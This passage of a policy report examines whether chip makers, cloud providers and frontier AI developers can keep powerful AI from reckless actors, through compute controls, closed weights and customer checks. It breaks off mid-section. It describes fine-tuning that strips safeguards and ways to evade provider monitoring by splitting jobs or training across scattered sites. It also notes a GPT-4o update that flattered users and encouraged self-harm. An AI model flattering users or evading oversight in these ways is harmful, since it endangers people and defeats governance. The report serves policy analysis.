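# Can a few AI developers and compute providers keep control over who deploys powerful AI?

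## What the gatekeepers control and what it would take for them to last

Powerful AI reaches its users through a small number of companies. Some design and manufacture specialised chips. Cloud companies fill data centres with those chips and rent them out. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest capability of the day and sell access to them. Each of these companies can refuse a customer, who then cannot go ahead without finding the same thing elsewhere. A gatekeeper is a party that can stop someone else's harmful act by withholding something the act needs. Observers disagree about whether these companies can keep powerful AI away for years from reckless actors, meaning people, companies or states that would deploy it with serious risk to others, through malice or carelessness. The companies' control may instead weaken over time,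 as political parties' control over who could run for high office did.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to chart the links among about 9,700 organisations. Most of these could probably refuse a customer without stopping that customer, because another supplier would step in. A refusal matters more at a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few suppliers that customers can't easily get round a refusal.

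### From the chip to the user

Suppose a start-up wants to build an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) for breaking into computer networks, and to sell it to anyone who pays. It would also like to train the underlying model itself.

The start-up needs chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips in AI data centres, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how TSMC in turn depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. If ASML refused to sell these machines, it would hinder anyone trying to build a factory for the best chips, but the effect would be slow because chips already sold would keep working. If TSMC refused to manufacture a designer's chips, the designer would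 have none to sell. If Nvidia refused to supply the start-up, the start-up could try to rent Nvidia's chips from someone else. Nvidia's control over its largest customers is also limited. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft now design chips for their own services, although they still need a factory to make them.

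The start-up would probably rent in any case, as most AI developers do. A compute provider (a company that rents out computers with AI chips) keeps possession of the machines and can cut a customer off. Few other inputs to AI allow this. Sastry and colleagues contrast chips, whose capacity is unavailable to others while one user has it, with published data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Skilled staff, another input, can refuse to do the work. Protests by Google's employees led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US defence contract.

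By refusing service, compute providers could stop the start-up from training a frontier model or selling its agent to a mass market, but they could hardly stop it from running a few copies of a model it already had. In training, computers process vast amounts of data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that encode its abilities. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means applying the finished weights to a user's request. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) to train but only a few to run, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*. Training on that scale is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculated that one cluster of 20,000 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts. Serving a popular model to the public also takes thousands of chips, because so many people use it at once.

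If the start-up cannot train its own model, it can apply to use a frontier developer's. These developers mostly sell access to closed models, which run only on computers the developer controls or approves. The customer sends requests over the internet and receives answers without holding the weights. The developer can check who the customer is, filter requests, watch for abuse and close the account. It can therefore control even small-scale use, which refusing to supply chips would not prevent, because every copy of the model runs on terms the developer sets.

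### Why a release of weights is permanent

All of that depends on the developer keeping the model's weights private. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) places forms of access on a range from purely internal use to full publication of weights, data and code, and puts the critical boundary at public download. Before that point, the developer can decide how widely to give access. Anthropic, for example, released its Mythos model only to selected users because of cybersecurity concerns. Once the public can download the weights, the developer can no longer revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down.

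*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it released that model with open weights, and users download it more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Taking the model off the site would make it harder to find, but copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

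Safeguards are no more secure. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can easily switch off filters that sit outside it. A developer can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can reverse this by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to try, but raises concern about the highly motivated few, who may also be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

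Once a model's weights have been released, finding and deleting every copy is close to hopeless. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to preserve the option of restraining AI development, points out that copies are hard to account for even before release. Training spreads them across many chips and saves intermediate versions, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect.

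Hardware still partly limits who can deploy powerful AI. Serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes resources and expertise, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes the risk from them mainly to well-resourced actors. Barnett thinks it very likely that a dangerous model would run on a cluster too small for anyone to be monitoring. Both can be right, because a handful of data-centre chips is a large purchase for an individual but a minor one for a company. An individual who rents the chips instead is again subject to a compute provider's control.

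### Gatekeepers, regulators and monopolists

In legal scholarship, *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asked when the law should hold private parties liable for misconduct that they did not commit but could have disrupted by withholding their cooperation. Kraakman called this gatekeeper liability. It can apply to accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. An auditor, for example, can decline to sign a company's accounts. AI companies can refuse in the same way, whether a statute or their own policy requires it.

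Kraakman set four conditions for imposing such a duty, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
- Gatekeepers' private incentives to prevent it are missing or inadequate.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

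Kraakman also counted the burdens on innocent third parties, including the friction that policing creates between a gatekeeper and its other clients. Serious misconduct and weak incentives are reasons to compel a gatekeeper to act, whereas reliable prevention and affordable detection are necessary for the gate to work even if the gatekeeper volunteers. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) describes the conditions for justifying gatekeeper liability as numerous, complex and difficult to establish, and treats it as a supplement to holding wrongdoers themselves liable.

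A regulator can make rules and use the state's power to punish those who break them, while a gatekeeper can only withhold what it supplies. *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) describes gatekeepers as non-state actors able to change other people's behaviour where the state has limited capacity to do so. Regulators and gatekeepers often work together. When the US government prohibited sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations in October 2022, for example, chip companies had to refuse those sales. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar position for compute providers, between the regulator and the AI company. It models this role on airlines, which verify passengers' identities and deny boarding, and on banks, which keep records and check customers to stop money laundering.

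*Online Gatekeepers to Commerce and Culture* (Yun, 2021) notes the return of the terms "gatekeeper" and "bottleneck" in competition policy debates about large digital platforms, where the complaint is usually that a dominant company exploits its control over access. Whereas a monopolist restricts supply to earn more, a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense turns away a paying customer to prevent harm, and usually earns less as a result. Market concentration helps with both. It makes harmful customers easier to block because fewer suppliers have to refuse them, but it also lets a few companies set the terms of access and keep competitors out, as Cen and colleagues warn. An outsider may struggle to tell a refusal on safety grounds from one that protects a market.

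### Three kinds of reckless actor

A restriction that stops one reckless actor may not stop another. Zhang proposes describing threat actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. An individual misusing AI alone, a careless company and a hostile state differ on nearly all of them.

The lone misuser might be someone with a grudge who wants help writing a computer virus. Such a person has little money or skill and depends on a model that somebody else hosts, so a frontier developer's filters and account checks can provide most of the protection. But there may be many such people among millions of ordinary customers, and each needs only one adequate model without safeguards.

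A careless company, like the start-up with its hacking agent, has skill, money and a registered address, so it will pass an identity check. It needs computing power in bulk, which gives compute providers leverage over it but also makes it a customer they would be sorry to lose. Courts can also fine it, and its victims can sue. The hardest case is a careless frontier developer. It doesn't need another developer's approval to deploy its own model, and the cloud companies that could refuse to serve it are often its partners, as Microsoft has been for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have been for Anthropic.

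A hostile state has the money, organisation and time to try to steal weights by hacking or through an insider, and foreign legal penalties do little to constrain it. Against such a state, account checks matter less and control of the chip supply chain matters more, because copying a file is far easier than reproducing ASML's machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Developers' control over access to their models still matters somewhat, at least against weaker states. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a model on public sale, might help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

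### Four tests of durability

Whether a gate lasts depends on coverage, detection, willingness and authority. The first three follow from Kraakman's requirements of reliable prevention and affordable detection. His requirements don't include authority because he was asking what duties the law should impose, and a gatekeeper with a legal duty to refuse already has the right to do so.

Coverage means that there is no bypass, or way to reach the same end without the gatekeeper. Zittrain's history of file sharing shows how a gate can fail for lack of coverage alone. Copyright holders could pursue central websites and services as long as file sharing depended on them, but newer peer-to-peer software removed that layer by connecting users to one another. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed such software, but the decision had no practical effect on the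 spread or use of such programs. For a closed model, the obvious bypass is an open-weight model of similar ability. For a compute provider, it is a competitor in a more permissive country, and Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

Detection means that the gatekeeper can tell whom to refuse. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know their clients from long dealings and can watch them more closely. A chip seller that checks a buyer's name against a list is a bouncer, while a frontier developer that monitors how a customer uses its model is closer to a chaperone. Compute providers fall in between. Heim and colleagues judge that providers can probably use billing records and basic technical data to distinguish training a model from running one and to measure how much computing a job consumes,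 but that they cannot establish what data went into the training without access to the customer's code and data. A provider could see that the start-up was training something large, but not that the product was for breaking into networks.

A gatekeeper passes the test of willingness if it keeps refusing even when doing so hurts its own interests. Laidlaw notes that gatekeepers usually do not profit from the misconduct they can prevent, which is part of what makes them useful to the law. AI companies fit that description poorly because they charge for use, including use by reckless customers. Accountants, lawyers and bankers had a similar problem, since they exist mainly to provide services for a fee, and *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) attributes the scandal at the energy company Enron partly to failures among them. A gatekeeper defects when it lets through what others expected it to refuse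 because refusing would lose it money, power or position, and this can happen even at a chokepoint with perfect coverage.

Authority is the recognised right to refuse. Companies that police others can end up with what *The New Gatekeepers* calls "an expansive area of unaccountable authority", and people who resent that have grounds for challenging it. Laidlaw points out that private gatekeepers are not agents of the state or bound by the norms of public service, and that the people they shut out have rights, including free expression and privacy. A challenge could come from customers, courts or a government that wants the product for itself. If the challenge succeeded, the company might still own the chips or the weights, recognise a reckless customer and prefer to refuse, but it would no longer be able to make that decision.

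## The view that scarce chips and closed models can keep reckless actors out

The most hopeful view is that AI developers and compute providers can use the scarcity of chips to stop reckless actors from training powerful models, and can keep the best models closed to stop those actors from using somebody else's. Nobody can recall a published algorithm or released weights, but frontier AI also needs large numbers of chips, which very few companies know how to make. The main proponents don't expect companies to manage this alone and want governments to support these controls.

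### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues, a group of 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, compared computing power with the other ingredients of AI: data, algorithms and skilled people. They rated each ingredient on how easily an outsider can detect it, deny someone access to it and measure it, and on how few suppliers provide it. Computing power scored high on all four properties, and no other ingredient scored high on any.

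Large AI data centres are hard to miss. They can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts, and by one estimate that Sastry and colleagues cite, only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. An owner might build one underground or inside another industrial site, although as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. A more serious limit is that satellite images don't show what a data centre is used for. Most large data centres run mainly ordinary software, so an outsider needs the operator's help to learn which customers are training AI. Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many smaller, less conspicuous sites.

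Whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, most simply by unplugging it. Ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. But the power to exclude others belongs to whoever has the chip, so a manufacturer that has sold one to a reckless buyer has no more control over it than anyone else.

Regulators can also count chips and look up their speed, so they can write rules with numerical limits. These limits measure the size of a project, which is only a rough guide to its danger. Sastry and colleagues think the amount of computing used in training is a good proxy for the risk from general-purpose frontier models, but not necessarily for narrow systems, such as some military ones, that need far less. Measurement also helps less once a model exists, because engineers can compress it to run on a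 wider range of hardware.

Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating only the use of a product and not its development, as most industries do, would not be enough for the most dangerous AI. Regulators would struggle to find every copy of a model that runs on a few dozen chips, especially if it had been stolen. A single use could also do harm far from the computer involved. If someone used a model to design a pathogen, for example, the design could circulate without the model. They therefore want controls on training as well, where the need for chips is greatest and hardest to hide.

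### How few suppliers there are

The fourth property, concentration, changes with the market. It remains most extreme in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. ASML is still the only company with commercial extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to Low, Turner and Dean (2026) in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Based on ASML's own history, they argue that forecasts of commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines should start from the late 2030s. For immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are older and less precise, they suggest the mid-2030s.

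Events have already cast some doubt on the second date. In July 2026, a month after that forecast, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that Chinese manufacturers would receive the first machines within the year. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put Chinese lithography at five machines a year against ASML's 130, and noted that China's EUV prototype had not yet produced any chips. In October, Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found China still far behind despite Chinese announcements of a breakthrough.

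TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of chips. TSMC's share of the advanced chips that AI needs is probably higher. Sastry and colleagues put it at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies supply it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, but it lost share to Samsung, not to a new supplier. In ordinary memory chips, a newcomer, the Chinese company CXMT, grew from 4% to 10% of the market over the same year.

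Chip design looks less concentrated than it used to, partly because people now measure it differently. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at more than 90%, but that market excludes the specialised chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. If those chips are counted, Nvidia accounts for a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon account for most of the rest.

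Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But other owners still have a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in May 2026 at the equivalent of around 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the five companies' share has stayed the same since the end of 2025, other owners have the equivalent of nearly six million H100s, while a frontier training run takes perhaps 100,000 at most. Smuggled chips would add to the six million, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves them out of its estimates for China.

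Control is therefore much tighter over future chips than over those already in use. A reckless actor with money can approach many owners for existing chips, but those owners all depend on the same few factories for the next generation. Barnett likewise judges that tracking new production would be considerably easier than tracking chips already sold.

Cloud companies still have a strong position, because even some of the largest developers rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both rented nearly all of them. But Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips, so an outside provider would have much less leverage over them.

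### How a cloud company could act as gatekeeper

Heim and colleagues propose that a compute provider could use its position to secure the models on its machines, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules. Suppose the start-up with the network-hacking agent asks to rent 20,000 chips for 90 days.

The provider would begin with a know-your-customer check of who the customer is and what the service is for. Providers already collect names, billing addresses, card details and the IP addresses customers log in from. Customers can fake much of this, so Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks' checks on high-risk clients, which can include tracing a company's ultimate owners and commissioning intelligence reports on them. Such checks are expensive, but few customers ask for enough chips to train a frontier model.

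Next, the start-up would declare what it meant to run, and the provider would compare the declaration with its own measurements. It can measure quite a lot without reading the customer's data:

- Billing records show which chips the customer rented, how many and for how long. The customer can hardly falsify these.
- Data from the whole cluster show how much power it draws and how much traffic passes between its computers. A customer could disguise the pattern, but probably at some cost in performance.
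- Data from individual computers, which some providers already collect, show how hard the chips and their memory are working.

Providers normally can't see the code, the training data or the settings of a training run.

A provider can draw two kinds of inference from these measurements. The simpler one, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting, gives the most computing that any training run on the account could have used. For the start-up, that is 20,000 chips over 90 days, or 1.8 million chip-days, multiplied by the speed of the chips. The start-up might have used it all on one large model or divided it among twenty small ones, and the provider would have to classify the workload to tell which. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a nearly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication among them and little internet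 traffic. A model serving the public would exchange far more data with the outside.

It is uncertain how reliably providers could classify their customers' workloads. In one research project that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field have mostly generated their data by running the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial provider would face. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider would misclassify about 50 of every 1,000 jobs, and some of those mistakes could lead it to report innocent customers to the government. A dishonest AI developer could make the task harder by dividing its work among several providers, much as money launderers split large payments to stay below the amount a bank must report. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form, so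 that somebody can add up a developer's work across providers.

In many cases, a provider would hand over its records only if it found a violation or received a lawful request from the authorities. For very large training runs, the law could require the provider to notify the government without being asked. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, set out to require this for foreign customers.

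The last step is for the provider to refuse service. It could close the start-up's account or take a milder measure, such as reducing the number of chips or pausing a suspicious job while it investigates. It could also withhold the chips until the start-up proved that it had notified the government. Heim and colleagues rate action against an account as highly feasible because providers already do it. They don't think a provider can currently block a particular model without looking at customers' code or data. If a few copies of the start-up's agent reappeared on other customers' accounts, the provider would probably not notice.

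The scheme thus works well for finding large projects but poorly for judging them, so the provider needs someone else, most likely a regulator, to tell it which training runs are unacceptable. The scheme must also cover companies that train models in their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues insist that calling this internal use should not exempt a company from the rules. Theft is another weakness. Heim and colleagues consider ordinary cloud security adequate against most opportunistic attackers if the customer also takes precautions, but "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers.

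### How a developer refuses users of a closed model

The developer of a closed model can see the content of each request, which the compute provider can't. Suppose the start-up gives up on training and opens an account with a frontier developer instead. The developer can ask for proof of identity before it grants access, or restrict the release of its most capable model to users it has vetted. A filter can block a request before the model processes it. If the request gets through, the model may still decline because the developer has trained it to, and a second filter can check the answer before the customer receives it. The developer can also look for patterns across weeks of use and suspend the account.

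A developer can't always tell a customer's intent from the content of a request. A request to find flaws in a piece of software could come from an attacker or from the engineer who has to fix them. The start-up could also divide its project into harmless-looking tasks, or come back under another name. Sometimes the developer doesn't deal with the customer directly. The big cloud companies also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, as Epoch AI notes, so a cloud company may be the one that checks who the user is.

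Some customers want a strong model's answers so they can train a weaker model on them, which is called distillation. Each request may be harmless, but enough of them can transfer much of the stronger model's ability to a model whose developer applies no such checks.

### Amodei's three requests

In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained which controls he wanted governments to adopt, and they did not include a ban on open-weight models. US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, and Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and accepted that dangerous ones may carry a higher risk than closed models. However, the ban under consideration would bind only legitimate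 American businesses, and people who plan attacks are unlikely to be among them.

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one a state trains in secret for its army and security services. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will be seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend.

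Amodei first asks the United States and its allies to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling. More computing power reliably produces more capable models, and China can make only a limited number of chips, so he concludes that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips. These measures address the first fear directly, and help with the second by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law.

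Amodei also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, because it takes much less computing than training a model from scratch and so lets Chinese developers get around part of the chip restrictions. He accepts that it can bring them within a few months of the United States, though he doesn't think it can help them catch up completely.

Amodei's third request is mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and he would use the results to judge whether open models are more dangerous and whether new training methods can make them safer. He concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because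 it also has an interest in preventing them.

Each of these requests is for governments to do something that Anthropic cannot do by refusing its own customers. The first two would also hold back its Chinese competitors, although Amodei denies that protecting the business is his aim. But they may not keep powerful AI away from reckless actors altogether. If distillation brings Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier, chip controls may preserve an American lead, but somebody who would release a dangerous capability could still obtain it soon after American developers do. The request for testing in both the United States and China is meant to reduce that risk, and it is the only one that no American gatekeeper or government could carry out alone.

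### Barnett's conditional version

Barnett makes the more cautious claim that governments can still restrain AI if they want to, but only if they act now to protect the means of doing so. He envisions a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing. To enforce the limit, governments would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, check what the chips were doing and track new ones from the factory. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, including work on more efficient algorithms and on training across scattered sites. Each state would apply these rules at home and let other states verify that it did. People could go on using existing AI models, which would limit the economic cost.

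He aims to prevent the training of "catastrophically dangerous" models, because containing one after training would require monitoring every cluster large enough to run it. His broad definition covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either. A system that is very good at AI research could qualify even if it had no obvious use as a weapon.

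Barnett then lists 15 developments, in four groups, that could remove the option of restraint, and estimates how hard each would be to undo.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Erosion of the training limit | Algorithms become more efficient; new methods get more ability from less training | Developers learn to train across scattered small clusters; restrictions on research fail | |
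| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; the weights get out; a model that can operate without people gets out | | |
| Loss of political feasibility | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more states, or major powers go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats of enforcement lack force |

The five developments that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse all involve information, either a better method or a finished model. This fits the contrast that Sastry and colleagues draw between chips and ideas. A government can in principle find and empty a hidden data centre, although Barnett thinks this would take great political effort. It can't make researchers forget a more efficient algorithm, so control over chips loses value if knowledge keeps spreading, even when every chip is accounted for. Barnett's developments also make one another worse.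 For example, untracked chips matter more as algorithms improve, because a smaller hidden cluster is then enough to train a dangerous model.

The political developments look more encouraging, since a government that refuses inspections today may accept them after a change of leadership or a frightening incident. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But a government's change of mind would come too late if someone had already trained a dangerous model, because no state could prove to the others that it had deleted every copy.

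His recommendations would let governments make use of the companies' present position. He wants new AI chips to work only if they report their location, and he wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies instead. Export controls on chipmaking equipment would keep the number of factories small. Governments would also require developers to report new capabilities, fund better ways to monitor chips, and start talks between the United States and China. He presents these measures as fairly cheap and as useful even if nobody imposes the full regime.

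Barnett cannot give governments a deadline for acting, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can tell what a model will be able to do until its developer has trained it. He thinks governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it, so he advises them to act before the evidence is clear.

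## The view that gates only delay access, and that the delay is worth having

Barnett's plan depends on governments restricting research into more efficient algorithms. People who hold a second view expect that research to continue anyway. They think a gate can delay the spread of a dangerous capability to reckless actors but can't prevent it, so what matters most is how defenders use the time.

### Why capabilities get cheaper

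*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. The cost fell because chips provided more computing per dollar and better algorithms needed less computing to get the same result.

As training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys a better model (the performance effect). Suppose a frontier developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each keep their training budget constant. The frontier developer reaches a dangerous capability first. Later the company can afford to train a model with the same capability, and eventually the individual can too, but by then the frontier developer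 has a stronger model. A capability can therefore spread widely while the leader stays ahead. Leaders have also widened the gap by increasing their spending much faster than others and keeping their best algorithms secret. They lose their advantage mainly where there is little left to improve, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), uses the same trend to separate two policy aims. A government may want to track or restrict the most advanced models at any given time, which she calls a frontier target. Those models will keep needing enormous clusters of chips, so the government knows where to look. Or it may want to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, away from everyone who might misuse it. This is a fixed-capability target, and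 it gets harder to meet every year. Toner compares it to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants but would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner doesn't conclude that governments should give up. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a frontier model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available, when defenders know what is coming and can prepare. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute calls much the same thing "preparation time". Toner supports modest restrictions that lengthen the buffer, including the current practice of keeping the newest models closed. She also wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities, since an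 earlier warning gives defenders more time even if the ability spreads no later.

### How long the delay lasts

A simple model gives a rough idea of the length of the delay. Suppose that when a frontier developer first reaches a capability, training takes R times as much computing as an outsider can afford. Better algorithms divide the requirement by g every year, and the outsider's computing power grows by a factor of h. After t years the requirement has shrunk by a factor of g to the power t, while the outsider's computing has grown by h to the power t. The outsider catches up when these two changes together make up the original gap, that is, when (gh)^t = R. Solving for t gives:

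delay in years = ln R ÷ ln(gh)

If a frontier developer trains on 100,000 chips and the outsider can afford 100 of the same kind for the same period, R is 1,000. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so h is about 1.4 for an outsider with a constant budget. *Trends in GPU price-performance* found nearly the same rate for the chips that AI researchers typically use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites hardware costs falling by about 30% a year, which also gives an h of about 1.4.

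The value of g is much less certain. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table gives the delay in years for g values of 3, 10 and 60, and shows what happens if the outsider's computing stops growing or the initial gap is ten times larger.

| Yearly fall in computing needed (g) | R = 1,000, h = 1.4 | R = 1,000, h = 1 | R = 10,000, h = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.8 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 10× | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
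| 60× | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

A much larger gap adds little to the delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of R. Keeping the outsider from getting more chips also adds little if algorithms improve quickly. Freezing the outsider's computing power adds about a year and a half when g is 3, but only about seven weeks when g is 60.

### Why the estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The lowest and highest estimates cover different periods and different kinds of training. The figure of 3× a year comes from earlier work by Epoch AI's researchers on models from 2012 to 2023, and covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Aaron Scher estimated 60× in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used models from 2023 to 2025 and counted improvements from post-training, the later stage in which developers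 teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

Scher picked several scores on an index of AI ability and found the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach each one. He then fitted a line through the models for each score to estimate how fast the requirement fell. Some of the lines rest on very few models, and the results range from about 2× a year to about 30,000×. The median is 16×, and the 60× figure is an average with weights he chose for each line. His overall guess is 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×. As a check, he compared two Qwen models. The newer one came out seven and a half months later and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to roughly 40× a year.

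The estimates also measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how fast the computing needed to repeat an existing result falls. Other researchers want to know how much algorithmic improvements advance the frontier, where nobody has a stronger model to learn from. Catch-up can be faster because followers can use distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case in which a distilled model kept 97% of the original's ability and took 3% of the computing to train. Catch-up is the right rate for calculating an outsider's delay, but gatekeepers have some control over it. If frontier developers could prevent distillation, g would be lower and the delay longer.

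Some of the measured progress in AI efficiency may not be available to small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates to two innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a very small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern holds, estimates of progress based on ever-larger frontier models partly reflect the models' growing size, and a developer who stays small will see slower progress. However, Epoch AI points out that the researchers extrapolated from their experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger.

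The estimates disagree because data is scarce. Developers often don't disclose how much computing they used, and some train their models to do well on the tests that researchers use to compare them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports direct estimates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, and calls the method "quite unreliable". *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives an estimate of 3.5× from the length of the tasks that models can complete, but uses only two families of models to work out how computing affects that length. In October 2026, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still found that published estimates differed by a factor of ten. His baseline is about 2.5× a year, though he was mainly interested in the cost of running models, which is a different quantity.

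Epoch AI's best guess is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Under the assumptions in the first column of the table, that range gives a delay of 1.6 to 6.7 years. Delays in the shorter half of that range seem more likely for an outsider who can copy from stronger models, since the lowest estimates of the multiplier mostly leave out distillation or post-training.

### What changes when somebody publishes the weights

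Even 1.6 years may overstate the delay, because the estimate rests on the assumption that every outsider has to train a model. An outsider who can download an open-weight model skips that step.

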